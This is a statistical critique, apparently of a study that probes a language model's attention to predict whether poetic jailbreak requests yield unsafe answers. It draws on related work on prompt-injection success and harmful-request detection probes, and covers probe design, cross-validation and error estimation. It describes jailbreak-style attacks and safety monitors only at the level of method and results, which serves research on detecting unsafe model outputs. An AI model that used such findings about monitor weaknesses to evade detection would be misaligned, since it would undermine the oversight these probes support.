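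| Version | Sentiment, Qwen3-8B: successes in 500 | Estimated AUC | Translation, Qwen3-32B: successes in 500 | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 178 | 0.98 | 443 | 0.91 |
| L1 | 265 | 0.98 | 462 | 0.90 |
| L2 | 43 | 0.93 | 359 | 0.84 |
| L3 | 50 | 0.97 | 294 | 0.81 |
| L4 | 0 | none | 187 | 0.78 |
| L5 | 0 | none | 190 | 0.74 |

The method seems accurate enough for this purpose. On the pooled counts, it gives 0.984 for sentiment and 0.83 for translation, close to the reported 0.986 and 0.851. Some individual estimates depend on few cases, such as the 43 successes under L2 on sentiment or the 38 failures under L1 on translation.

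For sentiment classification, the signal is clearly present within individual versions. The decision to accept or reject a prompt, taken alone and without assuming normal scores, has an AUC between 0.85 and 0.92 in each version with any successes. The evidence is weaker for translation with Qwen3-32B, where the estimated AUCs of 0.78 under L4 and 0.74 under L5 are not far above the poetry study's 0.709 and 0.722. The presence score's 0.707 also looks weaker, because differences between versions could account for all of it.

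### Does safety lie outside attention?

The safety probes reach an accuracy of only about 0.66 in both formats. Based on this, Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the relevant computation probably involves later components, such as the feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

The study did not probe those components, so it provides no evidence that the signal is stronger there. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine what happens to attention's output later in the model. The residual stream is also not separate from attention. It is partly a sum of the heads' outputs, so even if a probe on it predicted safety well, the information might have come from the heads.

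Even within attention, the features cover only the weights, and the heads' outputs may carry a stronger signal.

Three other explanations are compatible with the low scores.

Pooling across heads and layers may remove a signal that the attention weights hold. Qin and colleagues used separate heads and found that attention weights can predict a model's behaviour before it produces any tokens, at least for injections. Outcomes can therefore leave more than a weak trace in attention weights, though these results don't show that this is true for harmful requests in verse.

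Merging heads could harm the safety probe without harming the format probe. The features include separate averages for punctuation and figurative language, and verse and prose differ in both throughout the prompt. No feature was designed to capture a difference between refused and granted requests, and if that difference appears in only a few heads, taking the maximum over heads may hide it.

**Label noise.** Wrong verdicts lower the measured AUC even if the probe is good. Let a be the share of "unsafe" labels that belong to safe answers, and b the share of "safe" labels that belong to unsafe answers. If these errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, then:

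measured AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Label errors could reduce a true AUC of 0.95 to the 0.722 measured on verse only if the error rates in the two classes, a and b, added up to about 0.51, for example if a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong. That much error is hard to believe after three judges and a human check. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, the true AUC would be only 0.75.

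Labeling errors matter more for prose because unsafe answers are rare there. If the panel had wrongly marked 3% of the safe answers as unsafe, about 33 of the 125 "unsafe" labels would be errors. Even then, the true AUC would be about 0.78. Label noise may therefore explain part of the weak result on prose, but it probably doesn't explain most of the weakness in either format.

Response safety is a harder target than whether a model follows an injected instruction, which is a narrow question that fixed rules can settle. Safety depends on the content of a longer answer, and the requests cover many kinds of harm. A refusal and a harmful answer may also start from similar attention to the prompt. The translation estimates support this explanation. In the hardest cases, the AUC fell below 0.8 even though the probe had separate features for every head, so a score in the 0.7s can occur without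 merging heads.

The poetry features had an advantage because they cover the start of the answer, where a refusal may already have begun. The advantage may be small, since these features leave out attention to the answer's own words.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Qin and colleagues' success probe for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification had an AUC of about 0.97 after training on only 100 examples. The prose safety probe had nearly twice as many examples in each training set, and it had 72 features where the success probe had 1,152. But a weaker signal requires more data, so more examples might raise the poetry scores somewhat.

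Lossy pooling, a harder target, or both could explain the low scores. Computing separate features for each head on the same poetry prompts would test the pooling explanation. Testing the claim about later components would require probes on head outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, all with the same safety labels. Until then, the low scores support the narrower conclusion that these 72 summaries carry only a weak linear signal about whether Qwen3-14B's answer will be safe.

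### Request harm in head outputs

Sorokoletova and colleagues also describe models as processing verse largely independently of how they detect harmful content. They cannot test this with their dataset, because it contains only harmful requests. Other studies have compared harmful and harmless requests, but they used attention outputs instead of attention weights.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and data theft. The probes on attention outputs had a mean test accuracy of 0.90, and those on the residual stream 0.89. These similar accuracies suggest that attention outputs contain much of the information about harm that is in the residual stream.

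These scores come from very small samples. Each probe had ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, with a tenth of the data, or two prompts' worth, held out for testing. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets, so the probes may have learned differences in topic or wording. Shah and colleagues then tested all 55 probes together on new material, using the highest of the 55 probabilities as the prediction. The test set had 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.60 for the residual stream, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The words that triggered the employment scam probe included "say", "top" and "stopped", which also suggests that it had learned more about its training texts than about harm.

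*AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026), a larger study, found better generalisation. It trained probes at 15 positions in each layer of an uncensored Llama-3.1-8B, tuned to be helpful without safety constraints. Head outputs gave the highest accuracy of any position when only the best heads were counted, but the lowest when accuracy was averaged over all heads. This fits the lossy-pooling explanation, because a safety-related signal can be strong in some heads and weak in most others. The comparison is indirect, because *AISA* probed head outputs for request harm, whereas the poetry study probed attention weights for response safety.

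Song and colleagues' detector averages the predictions of the 16 best heads at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on about 8,000 prompts from four sources. With the standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.889 on held-out prompts from those sources and ranged from 0.722 to 0.966 on separate benchmarks with both harmful and harmless prompts. The lowest figure is for AEGIS-2, on which GPT-5-mini, a commercial model used as a detector, reached only 0.799. Using more heads, including uninformative ones, lowered accuracy only slightly in instruction-tuned models but more clearly in uncensored ones.

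Song and colleagues' results show why a request-harm score cannot be used as an outcome score. Their probes performed consistently across standard, safety-trained and uncensored models, and one fine-tuned for malicious use, even though these models' answers differ greatly. On two sets of harmful prompts, the uncensored Llama refused or gave only slight help in somewhat over 45% of cases and was more helpful in the rest. The probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests using its head outputs, but the model still answered many of the harmful ones.

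## Comparison with SVM and MLP probes

A linear probe can only draw a straight boundary. When it scores poorly, the features may lack the information or hold it in a form that no straight boundary can separate. Researchers therefore often train non-linear classifiers on the same features, and call the signal linearly accessible if these do no better.

Sorokoletova and colleagues compared their linear probe with two non-linear classifiers and concluded that the signal in their 72 attention features is linearly accessible. This is mostly right for format, although the non-linear classifiers made about half as many mistakes as the linear probe. For response safety, the comparison is too weak to show whether the signal is linearly accessible, especially on prose.

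### A pattern that a linear probe misses

Take two invented features, attention to figurative language (x₁) and attention to the harmful payload (x₂), on a scale where 0 is average. Suppose answers are unsafe when both features are high or both are low:

- unsafe: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- safe: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

A linear probe gives each case the score b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The scores of the two unsafe cases add up to 2b whatever the coefficients, and so do the scores of the two safe cases. The probe therefore cannot score both unsafe cases above both safe ones, even though the product x₁x₂ separates them perfectly.

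### How the two non-linear classifiers work

A support vector classifier (SVC) is a support vector machine (SVM) that sorts examples into classes. It scores a new example x by its similarity to the training examples xᵢ:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the training example, and aᵢ is a weight that training chooses. Many of these weights end up at zero, and the examples that keep a positive weight are the support vectors. The poetry study used the Gaussian kernel as its measure of similarity:

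K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

The kernel is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the four-case example, with γ = 0.5, b = 0 and all weights equal to 1, the unsafe case (1, 1) scores 1 + 0.018 − 2 × 0.135 = 0.75. The other unsafe case also scores 0.75 and both safe cases score −0.75, so the SVC separates the classes.

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If γ is large, each training example affects only its close neighbours, and the boundary can bend around individual cases. If γ is very small, the boundary can become almost straight. C caps the weights aᵢ. With a small C, the classifier can misclassify some training examples, while a large C pushes it to fit every one.

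Sorokoletova and colleagues tried 30 values of C between 0.0001 and 1,000 and chose among them by AUC within the training data. They left γ at their software library's default, which is 1/72 for 72 features with a variance of 1. Two random examples then have an average squared distance of 144, which gives a similarity of e⁻², or about 0.14. This γ is a reasonable middle setting, but they did not check whether another value would do better.

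The other classifier is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant and replaces negative results with zero. In the four-case example, two hidden units are enough to separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones. One computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 for both unsafe cases and 0 for both safe ones.

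The MLP in the poetry study has one hidden layer of 128 units and two output scores, one for each class. It has 9,602 parameters, compared with 73 for the linear probe. Dropout and early stopping limit overfitting. Dropout switches off a random 10% of the hidden units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate validation set has not improved for ten passes through the training data, and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss.

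Holding out a validation set left fewer examples for training. Each of the five random splits put about 72% of the data into training, 13% into validation and 15% into testing. The linear probe and the SVC used five-fold cross-validation, which trained on 80% and tested on 20% in each round.

### Scores in the poetry study

The accuracies below are averages over splits, with the AUC in brackets where the study reports one.

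| Label | Linear probe | SVC | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 0.985 (0.997) | 0.993 (1.000) | 0.993 |
| Response safety, prose | 0.673 (0.709) | 0.601 (0.652) | 0.638 |
| Response safety, verse | 0.658 (0.722) | 0.654 (0.717) | 0.671 |

On format, the gap of 0.008 between the linear probe and the SVC means roughly half as many mistakes, about 17 in 2,397 prompts instead of 36. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two probes were equally good and never failed on the same prompt, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 17 would occur only about 1% of the time. If they shared any mistakes, the probability would be even lower.

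The non-linear gain may arise because verse forms a compact cluster among the more widely spread prose, which a curved boundary can enclose but a straight one cannot. The straight boundary still avoids nearly all the mistakes that guessing would produce.

On prose safety, both non-linear classifiers score below the linear probe. Both can produce nearly straight boundaries, so their lower scores must come from a worse fit to the data or less favourable splits. The balanced prose set has only 244 answers, which leaves the MLP about 176 for training and 31 for deciding when to stop. Because the MLP has 9,602 parameters to fit from those 176 examples, its lower score is little evidence about whether the data has non-linear structure.

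The SVC and the linear probe were each trained on about 195 examples. The SVC's kernel weights every feature equally when it measures distance, so uninformative features add noise to the similarities it computes. The linear probe's L1 penalty can set the coefficients of such features to zero, which gave it an advantage.

The non-linear classifiers did better relative to the linear probe on the tasks with more training data. The SVC trails the linear probe by 0.072 with 195 training examples (prose safety) and by 0.004 with 960 (verse safety), and leads by 0.008 with about 1,900 (format). The MLP trails by 0.035 on prose safety, but leads by 0.013 on verse safety and 0.008 on format. Because the tasks also differ, this only weakly suggests that more examples would help the non-linear classifiers on safety.

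The MLP's results are also hard to compare directly with those of the other two classifiers, because its test sets contain different prompts. A prose test set has about 37 answers, so the 0.035 gap between the MLP and the linear probe is little more than one answer per test set. Sorokoletova and colleagues also tried other hidden layer sizes, two hidden layers, and no dropout, and accuracy varied by up to 0.04. They considered this small compared with the variation between splits, but it is larger than all three gaps between the MLP and the linear probe.

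### Comparisons with more training data

Ostmeier and colleagues had far more data, up to 30,000 training examples per dataset, when they predicted correct answers from the spread of each head's attention. They compared logistic regression with an MLP with two hidden layers and with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Averaging over their 17 combinations of model and dataset gives:

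| Classifier | Mean AUC | Mean AUC without one outlier | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.864 | 7 |
| MLP | 0.852 | 0.865 | 9 |
| Boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1 |

The outlier is the model Gemma-4-12B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The MLP scored only 0.650 there, while logistic regression scored 0.828 and the trees 0.816. The MLP could have represented a boundary at least as good as the linear one, but it failed to learn the signal in the features. A non-linear probe can therefore score low because its training failed.

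Without this case, logistic regression and the MLP are practically tied on average, and the MLP's largest gain in any combination is 0.026. This is much better evidence for linear accessibility than the poetry study's safety scores, because the classifiers had enough data to learn patterns much more complex than a straight line. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the MLP for Qwen3-8B has about 2.2 million parameters. That is 74 per training example, more than the 55 for the poetry MLP on prose, but a classifier can learn weak patterns from 30,000 examples that it could not learn from 176.

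Comparisons on hidden states also show small differences. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, predicted whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel raised the AUC from 0.720 to 0.734. Neither the SVM nor an MLP beat the linear probe at classifying types of error.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained linear and non-linear probes to detect harmful requests from the residual stream of four models, using a dataset with 86,800 training prompts. The non-linear probes had similar numbers of parameters. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. On a fifth of the training data, held out for choosing settings, the MLP beat the linear probe on every model, by 0.5 to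 2.0 points. On the separate test set, the MLP ranged from 0.05 points worse than the linear probe to 1.2 points better.

The largest drop was with Qwen3-30B, where a gain of 1.8 points on the held-back data disappeared on the test set. Some of what a flexible probe learns may therefore be specific to the prompts in its training source. The poetry study's verse all came from one language model, so the extra accuracy of its non-linear classifiers in detecting format may also not carry over to other verse. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, but they expect non-linear probes to need stronger regularisation there.

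### How powerful a probe should be

Even if a non-linear probe clearly outperformed a linear one, this would not prove that the model computes the property being probed, because a powerful classifier may work out something that the model never computes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues for simple probes for this reason. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and an MLP 97.3%. When they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag instead, the MLP still reached 92.8%, while the linear probe reached only 71.2%. Much of the MLP's high score on real parts of speech could therefore come from memorising words.

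They accepted that simple probes can miss information. On the harder task of finding which word governs another, MLPs were more accurate than the closest equivalent of a linear probe (92.8% versus 91.0%), even after tuning to discourage memorisation.

Memorisation is a less serious problem in the poetry study. The same words recur in training and test sentences, but the poetry study never tests a classifier on a prompt from its training data. For the format probe, it also keeps the verse and prose versions of a request on the same side of the split. Hewitt and Liang's advice to limit the size of an MLP is still relevant. In their experiments, dropout did little to curb memorisation, while a hidden layer of 10 units curbed it and kept part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2%. The smallest hidden layer in the poetry study had 64 units. With 10, the MLP would have 752 parameters.

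Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view and recommended the best-performing probe, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the features R reduce uncertainty about the label T. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy H, and a probe's expected loss L on new examples can never be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the features are known:

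I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − L

For two equally common classes, the label entropy H(T) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.60, the features contain at least 0.09 nats of information about the label. If an MLP lowers the loss to 0.55, they contain at least 0.14. The probe with the lower loss gives the closer estimate, and on this view there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the features encoding it.

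An awkward consequence of the argument, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, is that a model's internal vectors cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. In the poetry study, greedy decoding makes each answer a fixed function of the prompt. If no two prompts have exactly the same 72 feature values, which is likely with continuous numbers, the features in principle contain all the information needed to determine the answer, even though no classifier in the study gets far above 67% accuracy on safety. The scores measure how easily a classifier can extract that information from a limited number of examples, and Pimentel and colleagues say that ease of extraction still needs a formal definition.

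*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defended the distinction between informative features and a probe that learns the task, but found that the two camps' methods for choosing a probe largely agree. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes reporting accuracy together with complexity, and keeping every probe that no other probe beats on both. If complexity means the number of parameters, this rule would keep both the linear probe and the MLP for format and for safety on verse. For safety on prose, it would exclude the MLP, because the linear probe is simpler and more accurate.

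A test of linear accessibility must include a linear probe, and the non-linear probe it is compared with should be as good as the data allow. If the two perform equally well, this supports the claim that a linear boundary captures what a classifier can learn from these features. The claim does not cover information lost when heads and layers were pooled, because all the classifiers receive the same 72 numbers.

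### Making the comparison fair

All classifiers should use the same folds. Researchers can then count the prompts that only one of two classifiers gets right, which is more informative than comparing their averages. An MLP's validation set can come from within each training fold, although Sorokoletova and colleagues decided against this because the sets would have been too small for reliable early stopping. Training for a fixed number of passes, chosen using only the training data, would avoid this problem.

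All three probes should be tuned equally thoroughly. The poetry study chose the linear probe's penalty separately in each training fold. For the SVC it tuned C but not γ, and for the MLP it used one configuration throughout. Searching over γ would let the SVC fit boundaries ranging from nearly straight to strongly curved, and smaller hidden layers or a stronger penalty might help the MLP on prose.

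Learning curves, which plot the score against the number of training examples, would help interpret a tie between classifiers. Ostmeier and colleagues found that logistic regression levelled off at about a fifth of their training data, which is several thousand examples. The 1,200 verse prompts would allow training sets of 100, 200, 400 and 800, with the same test set for all three classifiers. If the MLP were still improving at 800 while the linear probe had levelled off, a tie at that size would not rule out a non-linear signal.

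## Cross-validation design and error bars

A probe's held-out score depends on how researchers divide the data and on which training steps use the test examples. The score also has a margin of error, because a different sample of prompts would have given a different score. In the poetry study, this margin is tiny for format but wide for response safety on prose, where the probe's accuracy on new data could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.77.

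Sorokoletova and colleagues evaluated their linear probe and SVC with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, or folds, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set once. The average of the five test scores estimates how well the same training procedure would do on new prompts from the same source.

### Stratified and grouped folds

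Stratified folds keep the class proportions of the full dataset. On verse, each test fold has about 240 answers, of which about 113 are unsafe. Without stratification, a prose test fold of 49 answers could easily have 28 unsafe answers and 21 safe ones. The training folds would then have a surplus of safe answers, so the probe would tend to favour the safe class, which is the rarer one in the test fold. On data with no signal, this bias pushes the average score below chance.

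For the format probe, the folds are also grouped, so the verse and prose versions of a request always fall in the same fold. The two versions share a topic and many technical terms. If the folds were random, about 80% of test prompts would have their counterpart in the training data, and the score would no longer measure how well the probe handles new requests.

The labels determine whether this leakage raises or lowers the score. If a classifier copied the label of the most similar training prompt, leakage would inflate its score for predicting response safety on both formats together, provided the two versions of a request often led to the same outcome. For format, the two versions always have opposite labels, so copying from the counterpart would always be wrong. Leakage would therefore probably have lowered the format scores. The effect on the linear probe would be small, because a probe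 with 73 parameters cannot memorise many of the 1,900 or so training prompts. The SVC is more susceptible because it scores each prompt by its similarity to training examples.

Grouping matters even more when many examples come from one source. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed the hidden states a model computes while it reasons step by step. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, they had 1.77 million states per layer from only 9,120 questions. They kept all the states from each question in one fold because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

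Even with grouping by request, if the benchmark contains two similar requests in different words, one can end up in training and the other in testing. Keeping each hazard category in a single fold would be a stricter test. Only tests on other datasets can show whether the format probe works on verse from sources other than DeepSeek-R1.

### Scaling and tuning within the training folds

Before training, Sorokoletova and colleagues standardise each feature:

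z = (x − μ) / σ

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training folds only, and the same values are used for the test fold. Computing them on all the data would let the test prompts influence training, but only slightly, because neither depends on the labels.

Leakage is much more harmful in steps that use the labels. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, describe earlier findings that choosing features with the full dataset before cross-validation could bring the estimated error close to zero even when the classes did not differ. The poetry study avoids one such risk by taking its layer groups from the separate set of 20 verse-prose pairs.

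The training procedure also has to choose C, the inverse of the penalty's strength. A smaller C means a stronger penalty and smaller coefficients. Sorokoletova and colleagues use nested cross-validation, which places a second loop inside each training set:

1. Set one outer fold aside for testing and divide the other four into five inner folds.
2. For each of 30 values of C between 0.0001 and 1,000, train on four inner folds and compute the AUC on the fifth. Repeat until each inner fold has served once for validation.
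3. Choose the C with the highest average AUC and train a new probe with it on the whole outer training set.
4. Score this probe on the outer test fold.

The values of C are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 1.74 times the one before. Each round takes 30 × 5 + 1 = 151 training runs, so the five rounds, one per outer fold, take 755. The selected C can differ between rounds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of C, rather than any single probe.

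Sorokoletova and colleagues do not say whether the inner folds of the format probe also keep the two versions of a request together. Splitting the versions across inner folds could lead to a worse choice of C, but it would not contaminate the outer test fold.

### Why tuning on the test folds flatters a probe

A simpler design would drop the inner loop, run ordinary cross-validation for each of the 30 values of C and report the best average score. This overstates the probe's performance because each score depends partly on chance, and choosing the highest favours values of C that happened to do well on these particular folds.

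Varma and Simon give a simple argument for why this happens. Suppose K settings are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be above or below the true error. If the estimates are independent, the probability that the lowest one is too low is:

1 − (1/2)ᴷ

With five settings, this is already 97%.

They also measured the effect on simulated data. Each dataset had 40 samples and 6,000 features, with no difference between the two classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned a classifier that assigns each sample to the class with the nearest average, and took the lowest cross-validation error as the estimate of its true error. This estimate averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For an SVM with two tuned parameters, the average was 41.7%.

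Nested cross-validation estimated the nearest-average classifier's error at 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. A likely cause is that holding out one sample leaves 19 training samples from its class and 20 from the other, an imbalance that stratified folds avoid. Varma and Simon instead attribute the difference to training on 39 samples rather than 40, but a smaller training set should not increase the error when there is nothing to learn.

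*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that tuning on a noisy score can overfit the settings, just as training can overfit the coefficients. The noisier the score, the greater this risk. In the prose safety probe, each inner validation fold has only about 39 answers, so its AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.08. Nested cross-validation does not make the choice of C less noisy, but the score it reports reflects any performance lost to a poor choice.

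The upward bias from reporting the best setting would probably have been modest in the poetry study. If five equally good settings had independent errors of 0.03, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.67 on 244 answers, the best score would be about 0.035 too high on average. In practice, the bias would be smaller because neighbouring values of C give almost the same probe and all are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are largely shared. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a chemistry study, notes that the bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

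Nested cross-validation of C does not correct for choices made outside the inner loop, such as how to pool heads, how to divide the answer into phases and which token groups to use. If researchers try several versions of these and keep the one with the best score, that score will tend to be too high.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, shows how large this effect can be. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces or places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard analyses, varying the classifier, the number of features and the amount of smoothing. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some analyses reached 71% with only four.

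### Balancing the prose answers

Sorokoletova and colleagues balanced the prose set at 122 safe and 122 unsafe answers. They drew five samples of safe answers and ran five-fold cross-validation on each resulting set, which gave 25 test scores.

The five draws differ mainly in their safe answers. Two random draws of 122 from the 1,072 safe answers share about 14 on average, and all five together cover about 486 different ones. The unsafe answers are nearly the same each time because only 125 exist, so any two sets of 122 share at least 119. Repeating the draw therefore makes the results depend less on which safe answers were chosen, but it adds almost no new evidence about the unsafe ones.

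Mehrafarin and Konstas balance only the training data and test at the natural class proportions. With this design, every safe prose answer could serve as a test case, and AUC would still be easy to interpret. The gain in precision would be limited, though. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of an AUC of 0.709 would fall from about 0.033 with 122 answers in each class to 0.027 with 125 unsafe and 1,072 safe answers. The main constraint is the shortage of unsafe answers, and only adding requests that lead to them would remove it.

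### What the reported spreads measure

The poetry study reports each accuracy with the standard deviation of the scores across test folds, not the standard error of their mean.

Much of the variation comes from the size of the test folds. If a probe classifies each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on n items has a standard deviation of:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

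| Probe | Accuracy | Items per test fold | Binomial error | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.985 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Response safety, verse | 0.658 | 240 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Response safety, prose | 0.673 | 49 | 0.067 | 0.087 |

The reported spread for format, and for safety on verse, is about what the binomial formula predicts. But five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so this agreement does not prove that all five probes are equally good. If the scores were normal and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

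On prose, one answer changes a fold's accuracy by two percentage points, so large swings between folds are inevitable. The reported spread is still larger than the binomial error. If the variances add, other sources of variation would need to contribute a spread of 0.055 to explain the difference. Part of this could come from the small training sets, since probes trained on different sets of 195 answers may have quite different coefficients and values of C.

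### Why the folds are not independent

A common way to get a standard error is to divide the spread by the square root of the number of scores. For prose, this gives 0.087 / √25 = 0.017, which is too small.

Accuracy on balanced classes is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe answers. If the probe is right on 67.3% of the 125 unsafe answers, its accuracy on that class has a sampling error of 0.042, which contributes half as much, 0.021, to the error of the average. If the probes from different draws mostly agree on each answer, more draws cannot reduce the standard error below 0.021, because of the unsafe answers alone.

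Scores from different folds are also correlated for a more general reason. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have three of their four folds in common, and each test fold is part of the training set in the other four rounds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, divide the variance of the average score into three parts. With n examples and m in each test fold, it is:

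σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ

Here σ² is the variance of the error on a single example. The covariance of two errors in the same test fold is ω, which arises because the same probe makes both predictions. The covariance of two errors in different folds is γ, which arises from dependence between the training sets.

Even a tiny γ matters because it applies to so many pairs of examples. For the 1,200 verse answers, a correlation of 0.001 between errors in different folds would contribute as much variance as the σ²/n term. The spread across folds does not reflect this correlation, because a shift shared by all folds changes their average score but not the differences between their scores.

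Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no formula based on the cross-validation errors gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every data distribution. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds does not fix this, because every repetition uses the same dataset.

### An approximate correction

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose ways to allow for the choice of training set when estimating the variance. A widely used correction that goes back to their work is:

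standard error ≈ s × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

Here s is the spread of the scores and J is their number. The usual formula has only the 1/J term.

The extra term comes from assuming that every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the average is then E[s²] × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)). The correction sets ρ to the share of the data used for testing, which is 0.2 in five-fold cross-validation. This makes ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to 1/4, the same as n_test/n_train.

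For prose accuracy, the standard error is 0.087 × √(1/25 + 1/4) = 0.047, almost three times the uncorrected value. Increasing the number of scores from 25 to 100 would lower it only to 0.044. The ranges below are ±2.06 standard errors for 25 scores and ±2.78 for five, based on the t-distribution.

| Probe | Accuracy, approximate 95% range | AUC, approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.974 to 0.996 | 0.993 to 1.000 |
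| Response safety, verse | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Response safety, prose | 0.58 to 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

These ranges rely on a rule of thumb that assumes a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of scores. The 25 prose scores are not equally correlated, because the five folds within one draw have separate test sets, while folds from different draws can share test answers. The standard error for prose would be 0.034 with a correlation of 0.1 and 0.073 with a correlation of 0.4. The larger standard error gives a range of 0.52 to 0.82, which is still above chance.

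Varoquaux's simulations offer a rough check on the correction. He trained a linear SVM with a true accuracy of about 75% and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Ninety percent of the differences fell within about ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. Scaling his results to 244 examples gives about ±4.5 points for repeated random splits and ±6.5 for testing on one example at a time. At the same 90% level, the correction gives ±8 points for prose, so it is probably somewhat cautious. However, Varoquaux warns that errors can be larger when the examples are correlated or the classifier is unstable.

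His simulations also confirm that uncorrected standard errors are too small. With 50 random splits, the limits calculated from the spread across splits were about a quarter as wide as the true ones. Most of the true error came from the limited number of test examples. A classifier he fixed in advance, using knowledge of how the data was generated, had similar errors.

The gap between format and safety is much larger than any of these margins. The margins make it less certain that the safety signal is weak, since an AUC of 0.82 would be close to 0.851, the lowest that Qin and colleagues found for injection success. The AUCs for verse and prose differ by 0.013, which is well within the margin of error, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 if the two estimates are independent.

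### Permutation tests that respect the pairs

A permutation test asks whether a score could have arisen without any relation between features and labels. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure, including the inner loop, and record the new score. They do this many times and compute:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

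With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For one of the five-fold probes, the shuffles require about 750,000 training runs, but each run uses only 72 features and at most about 1,900 prompts.

The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. For the format probe, researchers should decide at random for each request whether to swap its verse and prose labels, so that every pair keeps one label of each kind. Shuffling all the labels freely would give some pairs two verse labels, which never happens in the real data.

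The dataset for the verse safety probe has no pairs, so researchers can shuffle the labels across all 1,200 answers. For prose, they should shuffle the labels of all 1,197 answers once and then draw the five balanced sets. If they shuffled each balanced set separately, the same answer could count as safe in one set and unsafe in another. The shuffled scores would then vary too little, and results would reach significance too easily.

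A safety probe trained on both formats would need another method. Researchers could shuffle outcomes between requests, moving each request's verse and prose outcomes as a pair and keeping each outcome with its format. This preserves the rate of unsafe answers in each format and any tendency for the two versions of a request to have the same outcome. A high score could then not come from detecting verse alone.

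Sorokoletova and colleagues report no permutation test, but their safety scores would almost certainly pass one. If shuffled accuracies on verse varied around 0.5 with the binomial error for 1,200 answers (0.014), the real score of 0.658 would be about 11 standard deviations higher. Even if dependence between folds tripled that error, the score would still be well outside the shuffled range. A small p-value would show that the features are related to the outcome, but not how accurately the study measured the strength of that relation.

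### A bootstrap over requests

A bootstrap can estimate the margin of error. Researchers randomly draw as many requests as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so some requests appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the score on this sample and repeat the process, for example 2,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of the scores is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

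The resampling unit should be the request, so that its verse and prose versions enter or leave the sample together. If the format probe tends to fail on both versions of the same request, the 2,397 prompts contain less information than 2,397 independent prompts would. If both versions always failed together, the standard error would be 0.0035, which is 1.4 times the binomial value of 0.0025. For prose safety, all of an answer's predictions from the five draws should also stay together.

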